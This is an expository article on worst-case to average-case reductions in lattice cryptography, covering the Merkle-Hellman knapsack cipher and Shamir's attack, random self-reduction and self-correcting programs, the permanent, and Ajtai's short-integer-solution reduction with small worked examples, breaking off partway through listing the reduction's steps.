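# Worst-case to average-case reductions in lattice cryptography, and what they show about worst-case assumptions in alignment research

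## Hard in the worst case, hard on average, and why encryption needs the second

A worst-case to average-case reduction is a proof in computational complexity theory that anyone who can solve randomly drawn instances of one problem can also solve every instance of another, including the hardest. Cryptographers use such proofs to justify their trust in random keys. The best-known examples concern lattices, regular grids of points in spaces of many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved one in 1996, and Oded Regev proved another in 2005 for a problem called learning with errors, from which much of today's quantum-resistant encryption derives. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, disagree about whether to plan for the worst case or the typical one. In lattice cryptography, mathematicians have worked out precisely how worst-case and average-case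 assumptions relate.

### Problems, instances and two kinds of hardness

A computational problem is a general question, such as how to split a whole number into its prime factors. An instance is one input to the problem, such as the number 8,633. Theorists measure the size of an instance by a number n, usually the number of digits in it. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs ten thousand steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs a 31-digit number of them. Efficient algorithms may make random choices as they run.

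The class NP contains the problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, even if finding them is difficult. Some problems in NP are NP-complete, which means an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

A problem has worst-case hardness if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Many instances may still be easy. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can find a factor of those. Average-case hardness also depends on a distribution, which is a rule for drawing instances at random. A problem is hard on average for a given distribution if no efficient algorithm solves more than a negligible share of the instances drawn from it. A share is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows.

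The definition counts the share of instances solved and ignores the mean running time, because a high mean doesn't make a cipher secure. If an attack takes centuries on a third of all keys and seconds on the rest, its mean running time is enormous, but the cipher is worthless. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, credit this observation to Adi Shamir, who made it in the early days of public-key cryptography. They also credit him with observing that even a high median is not enough, because a designer must also worry about the 1% of keys on which an attack runs fastest. In *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems*, Shamir asked for a complexity theory "less worst-case oriented" than the one then available.

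Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a small construction that shows how much worst-case and average-case hardness can differ. It starts with a logical formula and a random assignment of true and false to its variables, then publishes the formula together with its truth value under that assignment. Reversing this process means finding any assignment that gives the formula the published value. A method that did this for every formula would solve satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, so the task is hard in the worst case if P ≠ NP. Yet for many natural ways of choosing the formula at random, the task is easy on most of the published pairs.

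### The knapsack cipher

Cryptographers learned the same lesson from a real cipher. An instance of the subset sum problem, also called the knapsack problem, is a list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a target s. The task is to find a subset of the list that adds up to s. The problem is NP-complete. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one of the first public-key cryptosystems on it. In such a system, each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a private key for decrypting those messages.

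The scheme relies on some knapsacks being easy to solve. If each number in the list is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it, as in 2, 5, 9, 20, the list is called superincreasing, and the receiver can start from the largest number and work down. For the target 31, the subset must include 20, since the other numbers add up to only 16. That leaves 11, so the subset must also include 9, since 2 and 5 add up to only 7. The remainder is 2, which is in the list. Merkle and Hellman disguised a superincreasing list with modular arithmetic. Working modulo M means keeping only the remainder after division by M, so 43 and 2 are the same number modulo 41. Addition and multiplication work as usual, and one can undo multiplication by W whenever W and M have no common factor.

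The receiver keeps M = 41 and W = 15 secret, multiplies each number in the list above by 15 modulo 41, and publishes the results, 30, 34, 12 and 13 (in the real scheme, in shuffled order). A sender encrypts the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, which gives 55. The receiver multiplies 55 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 15, gets 31 modulo 41, and reads off the bits from the easy list. An eavesdropper sees only 30, 34, 12, 13 and 55, and faces what looks like a general knapsack. With about 100 weights, the best general method known at the time needed on the order of 2^50 operations. According to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, the scheme also ran more than 100 times faster than RSA, the rival system based on factoring.

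Shamir broke it in 1982. Write U for the number that undoes W. Each secret weight b and its public version a then satisfy b = aU − kM for some unknown whole number k, and dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

In the recommended parameters, the smallest secret weights are about 2^n, while a and M are both about 2^(2n), so the right-hand side is about 2^(−3n). Five fractions with known denominators a therefore lie within about that distance of one unknown number, U/M. Such close agreement is so rare that it usually determines the five values of k, and an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra finds them in polynomial time. The attacker does not know which five public weights correspond to the smallest secret ones, but there are only about n^5 choices to try. The attacker does not need the designer's U and M, because any pair whose ratio is close enough to U/M also turns the public list into a superincreasing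 one.

Shamir (1983), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*, stated the result for "almost all" of the equations that the scheme generates. Lagarias, in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, made this precise. If the ciphertext is longer than the message by at most a fixed factor, the attack runs in polynomial time and breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of all keys, for a constant c. The share of keys it fails to break therefore shrinks towards zero as keys get longer.

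None of this changed the worst-case hardness of subset sum, which is still NP-complete. The keys came from a special family of instances that was easy to solve. Odlyzko notes that experts had feared this from the beginning. They had also feared that many knapsacks with no hidden structure might be easy, and an attack using lattices showed that they were.

### What the holder of a key needs

A computer draws an encryption key at random, so the underlying problem must be hard for random instances, not just for the hardest ones. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out in *A Lattice-Based Public-Key Cryptosystem* that even a proof that no efficient algorithm factors every number would not guarantee RSA users that the numbers in their own keys are hard to factor. A user who could find the hardest number of a given length would be safe, but Ajtai (1998) notes in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity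 and Lattice Problems* that the user has "no way of knowing which is the 'worst' number".

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explored the gap by imagining possible worlds, each consistent with what had been proved at the time. In one, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hard instances exist, but finding one is itself intractable, so cryptography is no more possible than if P equalled NP. In another, Pessiland, people can easily generate hard instances, but not ones whose solutions they know. These instances are also useless for encryption, because the intended receiver has no advantage over an eavesdropper.

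Cryptography needs hard instances that come with their solutions, and a one-way function provides them. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute it but every efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random n-bit string x, has only a negligible chance of finding any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The person who drew x knows a solution, while anyone else has almost no chance of finding one efficiently. Multiplication of two large random primes is the standard candidate. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that encryption and electronic signatures are impossible unless one-way functions exist, and public-key encryption appears to need something stronger. The definition requires hardness on average, so a function that is hard to reverse only on rare inputs does not qualify.

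A problem is hard on average only relative to a particular distribution of instances. Software now solves many of the NP problems that arise in industry, but cryptography has survived because the random instances behind its keys come from a different distribution. According to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2024), Impagliazzo's scheme did not account for this combination.

### Which way a reduction points

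A reduction from problem B to problem A is a procedure that solves B by calling a solver for A. It proves that A is at least as hard as B, since an efficient solver for A would make B easy too. The direction is easy to get backwards. To show that a cipher is secure, cryptographers start with a problem they believe is hard and reduce it to breaking the cipher. A reduction in the opposite direction gives an attack, because it shows how to break the cipher using a solver for the hard problem.

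In a worst-case to average-case reduction, B is a problem P that people believe is hard in the worst case, and A is a problem Q with a distribution D on its instances. The two hardness claims differ in one quantifier.

- Worst-case hardness of P: for every efficient algorithm, *there exists* an instance of P on which it fails.
- Average-case hardness of Q: for every efficient algorithm, it fails on *all but a negligible share* of the instances that D produces.

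The reduction links them through a single efficient procedure R, fixed in advance. Given any solver S that succeeds on a non-negligible share of the instances from D, R solves each instance y of P with high probability by calling S. R usually treats S as a black box, sending it inputs and using its outputs without relying on how S computes them.

Suppose P is hard in the worst case, but an efficient S solves one in every n³ random instances of Q. Then R and S together efficiently solve every instance of P, which contradicts the assumption that P is hard. So no such S exists, and Q is hard on average.

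For a single problem, assuming worst-case hardness is weaker than assuming average-case hardness, although "worst-case assumption" sounds drastic in everyday language. Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, because an algorithm that fails on nearly all instances fails on at least one. The converse can be false, as the history of the knapsack cipher suggests. Average-case hardness is also easier to refute, since an algorithm with a modest success rate on random instances is enough, while refuting worst-case hardness takes an algorithm that solves every instance. A reduction lets the cryptographer assume only worst-case hardness for one problem and conclude average-case hardness for another.

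Worst-case to average-case reductions are rare. Researchers would like to start from an NP-complete problem, so that cryptography could rest on P ≠ NP, but there is evidence that the usual methods won't work. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no reduction that fixes all its queries in advance can connect an NP-complete problem to an average-case problem in NP. Their result doesn't rule out reductions that choose each query based on earlier answers, or that use the solver's internal workings. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still describes the general question of whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness as a central problem of the field.

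Worst-case to average-case reductions have been hard to find even for close relatives of Regev's problem. One is learning parity with noise (LPN), the task of recovering a secret from random equations modulo 2, some of which are wrong. Earlier reductions applied only when the share of wrong equations was too close to one half for public-key encryption. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a reduction at the low error rates that encryption needs. However, it assumes that two tasks about error-correcting codes are both hard for the same code, which is a more elaborate assumption than the hardness of a single classic problem.

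### Lattices, good bases and bad ones

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some independent vectors, which are called a basis of the lattice. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2), drawn as arrows from the origin on graph paper, have equal length and meet at a right angle. Adding and subtracting copies of them in every combination gives a tilted square grid of dots.

The arrows (11, 18) and (4, 7) generate the same dots, but they are a bad basis. They point less than two degrees apart, and their lengths are about 21.1 and 8.1, compared with 2.24 for the arrows of the good basis. Somebody who has only the bad pair can still reach the short arrow (2, 1) by taking two copies of (11, 18) and subtracting five of (4, 7), but those multipliers are not obvious from the pair. A method that goes back to Gauss finds them quickly in two dimensions, but no efficient method is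 known in several hundred dimensions.

The shortest non-zero vector of this lattice has length √5, about 2.24. Hermann Minkowski proved that every lattice contains a fairly short vector, with a bound on its length that depends on the dimension and on how densely the points lie, but his theorem doesn't provide a method for finding one. The lattice theorems use two worst-case problems about short vectors, both of which allow approximate answers. An accepted answer may be up to γ times as long as the best possible answer, where γ is called the approximation factor.

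GapSVP is the problem of estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a factor γ. In its usual yes-or-no form, the input is a basis and a number d, with a promise that this length is either at most d or greater than γd, and the task is to decide which. SIVP is the problem of finding n linearly independent vectors in an n-dimensional lattice, the longest of which is at most γ times as long as the longest vector in the best possible choice. In the drawing, the longest vector in the best choice has length √5, and the longest in the bad basis is about 9.4 times that. The bad basis is therefore a valid answer to SIVP for γ = 10 but not for γ = 9.

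A larger γ makes the problem easier, so the assumption that it is hard becomes stronger. Cryptographers usually state γ as a function of n. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, runs in polynomial time and guarantees a vector within a factor 2^((n−1)/2) of the shortest. At n = 100, that factor is about 800 trillion. Cai and Cusick knew of no efficient algorithm for factors that grow only like a fixed power of n, the range the lattice theorems need.

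In practice LLL does much better than its guarantee, and before 1996 cryptographers knew it mainly as a way to break ciphers. The remaining attack on knapsacks builds a lattice from the public weights and the ciphertext. For weights 30, 34, 12, 13 and ciphertext 55, the basis vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0, −30), (0, 1, 0, 0, −34), (0, 0, 1, 0, −12), (0, 0, 0, 1, −13) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 55). Adding the first, third, fourth and last gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), a very short vector whose first four entries are the secret message. Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that when the n weights are random numbers of more than about 1.55n binary digits, the message vector is the shortest in most such lattices. Anyone who could find shortest vectors could therefore read the messages without exploiting a flaw in the disguise. Six years before Ajtai's theorem, Odlyzko judged it prudent to assume that efficient methods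 for finding shortest vectors exist.

### What Ajtai set out to fix

Ajtai explained his purpose in a lecture to the 1998 International Congress of Mathematicians. Nobody can prove that any problem in NP is hard, so cryptographers have to assume that some problem is. There were two respectable choices, a famous problem that had long defeated mathematicians, such as factoring, or an NP-complete problem, relying on P ≠ NP. Either way, the assumption concerned the worst case. To get a usable key, cryptographers then had to draw instances at random, for example by multiplying two random primes with extra conditions to exclude weak instances, and assume that these were hard as well.

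Ajtai objected that this last step removes the reason for choosing a famous problem. Certain worst-case problems had been studied for hundreds of years, but average-case problems for only a few decades. The random version is also less clearly defined, because someone has to choose the details of the distribution, and each choice could introduce a mistake like the one in Merkle-Hellman. For some NP-complete problems, such as finding a closed route that visits every point of a network once, it is not clear what a good distribution would be.

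Ajtai's remedy was an average-case problem that is provably as hard as a well-known worst-case one. The long study of the worst-case problem would then count as evidence for the security of random keys, and the proof would specify how to generate them. Finding short vectors in lattices suited this purpose because it had a literature running from Gauss and Dirichlet through Minkowski. Micciancio (2015), in *Historical talk on lattice-based cryptography*, regards the choice of lattices as almost incidental, since Ajtai could have used any other problem and lattices happened to work. What is now called Ajtai's theorem shows that finding a short vector in a lattice from a certain random family is at least as hard as approximating short vectors in every lattice. Ajtai also required that a user be able to generate each random lattice together with a short vector in it, since hard instances without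 known solutions would have left cryptography in Pessiland.

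## Random self-reduction: disguising any instance as a random one

More than ten years before Ajtai's theorem, cryptographers knew of problems whose random instances are provably as hard as their hardest ones. The proofs use random self-reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a problem into random instances of the same problem, then uses their solutions to solve the original. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes were hard to break on average if an underlying problem was hard in the worst case.

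### Logarithms modulo 23

The powers of 5 modulo 23 begin 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8. The first 22 powers include every number from 1 to 22 exactly once, and then the sequence repeats. The discrete logarithm of a number to base 5 is the exponent that produces it, so the discrete logarithm of 8 is 6. With such a small modulus, anyone can find a discrete logarithm by listing the powers. For well-chosen prime moduli of many hundreds of digits, no published method for ordinary computers finds discrete logarithms efficiently.

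Suppose somebody wants the logarithm of 8 and has a solver that works for only some numbers. The solver may fail on 8, so the reduction sends it a disguised number instead.

1. Choose a random exponent from 0 to 21, say 9, and compute 5^9 = 11.
2. Multiply 8 by 11 to get 88, which is 19 modulo 23.
3. Send 19 to the solver, which returns 15.
4. Subtract 9 from 15 to get 6.

This works because multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents. If the subtraction gives a negative number, adding 22 corrects it, since the powers repeat every 22 steps. For example, the random exponent 20 turns 8 into 4. The logarithm of 4 is 4, so the logarithm of 8 is 4 − 20 + 22 = 6.

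The disguise hides the original number completely. As the random exponent r runs through its 22 possible values, 8 × 5^r takes every value from 1 to 22 exactly once. The solver therefore receives a uniformly random number, as it would if the original number were 7 or 12. Merkle and Hellman's disguise, by contrast, left a pattern that Shamir could exploit.

Suppose the solver succeeds on only 1% of the numbers in some large group, where a group here is the set of powers of one base for one modulus. Each new random exponent gives a 1% chance of success, whatever the original number was. Wrong answers do no harm, because anyone can check a logarithm by repeated squaring. To check that 15 is the logarithm of 19, we can square 5 three times modulo 23, which gives 2 for 5^2, 4 for 5^4 and 16 for 5^8. Then 5^15 is 5 × 2 × 4 × 16 = 640, which is 19 modulo 23.

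The chance that all k tries fail is 0.99^k, which is about 37% for 100 tries and one in 23,000 for 1,000. For a solver with success rate ε, n/ε tries reduce the chance of failure to at most e^(−n), so any non-negligible success rate is enough. Within one group, discrete logarithms are therefore either easy for every number or hard for all but a negligible share. A lemma in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (2023) follows the same steps in another kind of group and allows the solver to make random choices.

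### One group at a time

The proof also holds modulo 23, where every logarithm is easy to find. It shows that the logarithms in a group are all about equally hard to find, but not that any of them is hard. Even when a prime p has thousands of digits, a method that Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman published in 1978 finds logarithms modulo p quickly if p − 1 has only small prime factors. The reduction multiplies the number by 5^r but never changes the modulus, so it doesn't make a solver for one prime work for another, and the designer still has to choose the prime on other grounds.

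RSA has the same limitation. An RSA ciphertext is c = m^e modulo N, where m is the message and the public key consists of N and e. Multiplying c by s^e, for a random s with no factor in common with N, gives an encryption of s times m. An attacker who can decrypt 1% of the ciphertexts under one key can decrypt all of them by trying new values of s until decryption succeeds, then dividing out s. This does not show whether a randomly generated N is secure, which was Cai and Cusick's worry about factoring.

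Ajtai's theorem goes further because it reduces a problem on every lattice of a given dimension to a problem on random lattices from one family. The lattice is part of the worst-case instance, so the designer doesn't have to pick a good one. A comparable theorem for discrete logarithms would show that a solver for primes drawn from one stated distribution gives a solver for every prime. Ajtai's proof is also harder, since no single multiplication turns an arbitrary lattice into a random member of his family.

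### Repairing a program that is usually right

A random self-reduction shows that if some instances of a problem are hard, random ones are too. The same proof gives a self-corrector, which uses a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer for any input, with high probability. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) defines a self-corrector as a worst-case to average-case reduction from a problem to itself. Cryptographers use the reduction to argue that no program can be right on many random inputs, since it could then be used to solve every input, while programmers use it to make a mostly correct program reliable.

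*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) describes a very simple example from Richard Lipton. A program P is supposed to return its input unchanged, but sometimes fails. To recover the correct output for x, the corrector picks a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). The result is x unless P fails on one of those two random inputs.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld built correctors for more useful functions. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) starts with the remainder after division. Suppose a program computes remainders modulo 7 for numbers from 0 to 223, with some errors, and the user wants the remainder of 100. The corrector draws a random number, say 158, and writes 100 as 158 + 166, wrapping around at 224. Because 224 is a multiple of 7, wrapping around doesn't change the remainder. The program returns 4 for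 158 and 5 for 166. These add up to 9, which is 2 modulo 7, the correct answer.

The corrector repeats this with new random splits and returns the most common result. If the program is wrong on at most one input in eight, each split gives a wrong answer at most a quarter of the time, so the correct answer should be the most common. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's corrector for remainders tolerates this error rate. For multiplication modulo R, the corrector has to split both factors, and (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) expands into four products, so the tolerated error rate falls to one in sixteen. Reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million then takes about 166 repetitions, or 664 calls to the program.

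The corrector needs a program that is right on most inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to test this without a second, trusted program. Their tester for remainders draws two random numbers and checks whether the program's answers for them add up to its answer for their sum. A program that always returns 0 would pass, so another test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer, modulo R. For multiplication modulo R, Warmbrand gives a tester that very probably passes any program wrong on at most one input in 864, and very probably rejects any program wrong on at least one in 16. A program with an error rate between those two may pass or fail.

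Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a general definition that covers reductions with one or more queries. To compute f(x), the reduction makes k random queries and combines the answers, and it must give the correct result for at least three quarters of its random choices. The distribution of each query, taken on its own, may depend only on the length of x, but several queries together may reveal x, as 158 and 166 reveal 100. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit the first formal definition to Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian, who considered reductions with a single query. A single-query reduction also protects privacy, since a weak computer can use a powerful shared one without revealing its data. In the logarithm example, the owner of the solver learns nothing about the number 8.

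### The permanent along a random line

Lipton's best-known example is the permanent of a square table of numbers, or matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. The determinant has the same formula except that half the products have a minus sign. Efficient algorithms compute the determinant, but nobody knows one for the permanent.

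The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in its entries. To find the permanent of a matrix X, the corrector draws a random matrix Y of the same size and considers the matrices X + tY for different values of t, which form a line through X. Along this line, the permanent is a polynomial of degree at most n in t, so any n + 1 of its values determine it, just as two points determine a straight line. The corrector runs the program on the matrices for n + 1 non-zero values of t, reconstructs the polynomial from the results, and evaluates it at t = 0 to get the permanent of X.

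For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and work modulo 7. The permanent of X is 4 + 6 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Suppose the random matrix Y has rows (3, 1) and (5, 2). For t = 1, 2 and 3, the corrector sends the program these matrices.

| t | Rows of X + tY, modulo 7 | Permanent, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) and (1, 6) | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 4) and (6, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 5) and (4, 3) | 1 |

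For any polynomial q of degree at most 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). Here that gives 18 − 9 + 1 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7, without running the program on X itself.

Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, works out the error rate that this method tolerates. Each of the n + 1 matrices is uniformly random on its own, so if the program is wrong on fewer than one matrix in 3(n + 1), the chance that any of the n + 1 answers is wrong is less than one third. Repeating the process and taking the most common result makes the answer reliable. For 100 × 100 matrices, the program can be wrong on up to about 0.33% of inputs.

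Later researchers raised this limit by using more points on the line than the polynomial needs, so that correct answers can outweigh wrong ones. In *Permanental Rank versus Determinantal Rank of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*, Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty (2025) trace how the share of matrices on which the algorithm may be wrong rose from Lipton's small share, which shrinks as n grows, to a constant, then to almost one half, and finally to almost all matrices. These results need a modulus that grows with n. Modulo 7, for example, a line has only six points apart from X, too few to determine a polynomial of high degree. Ghasemi and colleagues note that for a fixed prime modulus, nobody knows whether computing the permanent for 99% of matrices is as hard as computing it for all of them.

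Complexity theorists care about this result mainly for what it implies about hardness. The permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, so, as Feigenbaum and Fortnow point out, an efficient method for random matrices would give an efficient randomised method for all these counting problems. The permanent's worst-case hardness is still an assumption for general algorithms, but it has now been proved for a restricted kind. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, need more than a polynomial number of operations to compute the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.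 Neither proof covers algorithms that can also work on the individual digits of the entries.

### What the disguise depends on

How many errors a reduction can tolerate depends heavily on whether it can check answers. A logarithm solver can be wrong 99% of the time because its correct answers are easy to recognise, while the correctors for remainders and multiplication rely on a majority vote. Matrix products can also be checked. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the reduction multiplies a random vector by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same vector. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) combines this check with a random line. The product (A + tX)(B + tY) has degree 2 in t, so three correct answers are enough to recover AB. If the program is right on only 1% of random pairs, all three answers are right at least about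 once in a million tries, and the check identifies those tries.

Each of these reductions also needs an algebraic identity that links the answer for one input to the answers for random inputs. For logarithms, the identity is that multiplying powers adds their exponents, and for the permanent, it is the formula that recovers a polynomial from its values. People have usually found such identities by hand, one function at a time, but *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes a method that runs a program on random values, uses regression to find candidate identities, and verifies them formally. Nobody knows a suitable identity for an NP-complete problem such as satisfiability, and there is evidence that none exists.

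The other requirement is that the reduction's queries follow a distribution the designer can sample. Adding a uniformly random number to any fixed number modulo 224 gives another uniformly random number, which is why the remainder corrector works for every input. A program might be right on 99.9% of the numbers people type in but wrong on most uniformly random ones. The corrector would then fail, because its queries are uniformly random.

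Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that the random choices are essential. Without them, a reduction would always make the same few queries for a given input. A solver could be wrong on all of those queries and still be right on almost all inputs, so the reduction would have to reach the correct answer even when every reply was wrong. It could then make up the replies itself and solve the problem without a solver, which means the problem was already easy.

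## Ajtai's theorem: random equations as hard as the hardest lattices

The average-case problem in Ajtai's theorem is to find a small solution to random linear equations modulo q. Cryptographers now call it the short integer solution problem, or SIS.

### Small solutions modulo 7

Given the four columns (3, 1), (5, 6), (6, 3) and (3, 2), the task is to find whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make the multiplied columns add up to (0, 0) modulo 7. The multipliers 1, −1, 1, 1 work, because the first entries give 3 − 5 + 6 + 3 = 7 and the second entries give 1 − 6 + 3 + 2 = 0.

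The task is hard only if the multipliers must be small. The multipliers 7, 0, 0, 0 always work, and the elimination method taught in school quickly finds less trivial solutions. Here it gives 0, 3, 1, 0, because three times the second column plus the third is (21, 21). When q is in the millions, the multipliers it finds are typically in the millions too.

An instance of SIS is a table A with n rows and m columns, whose entries are uniformly random whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. A solution is a non-zero vector x of m whole numbers, of length at most β, with Ax = 0 modulo q. In the example, n = 2, m = 4 and q = 7. If β = 2, the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) qualifies, since its length is 2, but (0, 3, 1, 0) has length √10 and does not. The bound β must be smaller than q to exclude the trivial solutions.

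SIS is itself a lattice problem. Adding or subtracting two solutions of Ax = 0 gives another solution, so the solutions of all lengths form a lattice in m dimensions, and SIS is the task of finding a short vector in it. The lattices produced by random choices of A are the random family in Ajtai's theorem. They have about n log n dimensions, more than the n dimensions of the theorem's worst-case lattices.

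### A hash function whose collisions are solutions

A counting argument shows that short solutions exist. There are 2^m ways to choose a subset of the columns, but only q^n possible totals modulo q. If m is greater than n log₂ q, two different subsets must have the same total. Subtracting one choice from the other gives multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, which form a solution of length at most √m. With n = 2 and q = 7, six columns are enough, because they have 64 subsets and there are only 49 possible totals. The four columns above have only 16 subsets, so the argument doesn't guarantee a solution. They happen to have one because the first, third and fourth columns add up to (12, 6), which equals the second column, (5, 6), modulo 7.

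*Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi, 1996) used the same argument to build a hash function, which turns a long string of bits into a shorter one. Two strings with the same output are called a collision. A digital signature is usually computed from a document's hash, so someone who can find collisions could get a signature on one document and attach it to another. The paper's function maps an m-bit string x to Ax modulo q. In the example, the strings 1011 and 0100 both give (5, 6). With the paper's suggested parameters, m = n² and q = n^7, the function for n = 100 compresses 10,000 bits to about 4,650.

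Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, but this doesn't show how to find one. Any two colliding strings differ by a vector of −1s, 0s and 1s, so finding a collision solves SIS with β = √m.

### Noise that hides the lattice

The reduction that proves SIS hard has to turn an arbitrary lattice into a uniformly random table A. Cai reports in *Some Recent Progress on the Complexity of Lattice Problems* that Ajtai was guided by the idea that all lattices look alike from far enough away. Ajtai's own proof used large cubes to get this effect. In 2004, Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev replaced the cubes with Gaussian noise, and their proof is now the standard one.

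Gaussian noise of width s follows a bell curve whose density at a vector v is proportional to e^(−π‖v‖²/s²), where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is about 0.4s. The simplest lattice is the whole numbers on a line. If we add noise of width 0.5 to a whole number and keep only the fractional part, the density of that fractional part is about 12 times as high at 0 as at one half. At width 1, the density at 0 is 19% higher than at one half. At width 2 it is only about 0.0014% higher, so the fractional part is almost uniform.

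In n dimensions, the basis vectors span a slanted box, called a parallelepiped, which corresponds to the interval from 0 to 1. Any point is a combination of the basis vectors, and dropping the whole-number part of each multiplier subtracts a lattice vector and moves the point into the box. The lecture notes *Worst-case to Average-case Reduction for SIS and LWE* compare the box to an interval with its ends joined.

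Micciancio and Regev defined the smoothing parameter of a lattice as the smallest width at which noise, moved into the box in this way, is close to uniform. The exact definition uses the dual lattice, which consists of all vectors w whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. For a tolerance ε, the smoothing parameter is the smallest s for which the sum of e^(−πs²‖w‖²) over all non-zero w in the dual lattice is at most ε. At that width or above, the moved noise is within statistical distance ε/2 of uniform, so replacing it with uniform points changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε/2.

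The smoothing parameter depends on the lattice but not on the basis. SIVP approximates λₙ, the smallest length r for which the lattice has n independent vectors of length at most r. For ε = n^(−log₂ n), which is negligible, the smoothing parameter is less than 2 log₂ n times λₙ. Fairly short noise is therefore enough to hide the lattice, even if all the basis vectors are very long.

### One round in two dimensions

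The lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 2) also has the bad basis (11, 18) and (4, 7). Suppose the reduction gets only the bad basis, and that q = 7. It draws four noise vectors, chosen here to give round numbers, and writes each as a combination of the basis vectors. The first is (1.3, 0.4), which is 1.5 copies of (11, 18) minus 3.8 copies of (4, 7). Rounding the coefficients 1.5 and −3.8 down gives 1 and −4, and subtracting these leaves 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying by 7 and rounding down gives the column (3, 1).

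| Noise | Copies of (11, 18) and (4, 7) | Fractional parts | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.4) | 1.5 and −3.8 | 0.5 and 0.2 | (3, 1) |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.8 and −2.1 | 0.8 and 0.9 | (5, 6) |
| (−1.1, 0.7) | −2.1 and 5.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | (6, 3) |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.5 and 1.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 | (3, 2) |

These are the columns from the first example, so a SIS solver may return (1, −1, 1, 1). The reduction combines the four noise vectors with the same multipliers and gets (−0.5, 1.5), which is −1.9 copies of (11, 18) plus 5.1 copies of (4, 7). Since the columns cancel modulo 7, these two numbers would be whole if the reduction had not rounded anything. The parts lost in rounding add up to 0.1 of each basis vector. Subtracting them leaves −2 and 5, and

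−2 × (11, 18) + 5 × (4, 7) = (−2, −1).

This is a shortest non-zero vector of the lattice, and both vectors of the bad basis are more than three times as long. The reduction found the multipliers without access to the good basis. In general, a round guarantees a shorter vector but not the shortest.

The new vector equals the combined noise, (−0.5, 1.5), minus the combined rounding error, (1.5, 2.5). It is short because both are short, which depends on the solver's multipliers being small. The trivial solution (7, 0, 0, 0) would have led to the lattice vector (2, −9), about four times as long. The noise is also necessary, because without it all four columns would be (0, 0), the solver could return (1, 0, 0, 0), and the output would be the zero vector.

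### The full reduction

In n dimensions, the reduction starts by using the LLL algorithm to find n independent lattice vectors, which may be up to 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the best possible. Let S be the length of the longest of these vectors. Each round has five steps.

1. Turn the independent vectors into a basis. A standard procedure does this and makes the longest vector at most about √n/2 times longer.
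2. Draw m noise vectors of width s = S/(4√(2nm)).
3. Move each into the box spanned by the basis, multiply its fractional parts by q and round down, to get m columns.
4. Give the columns to the SIS solver and check its answer.
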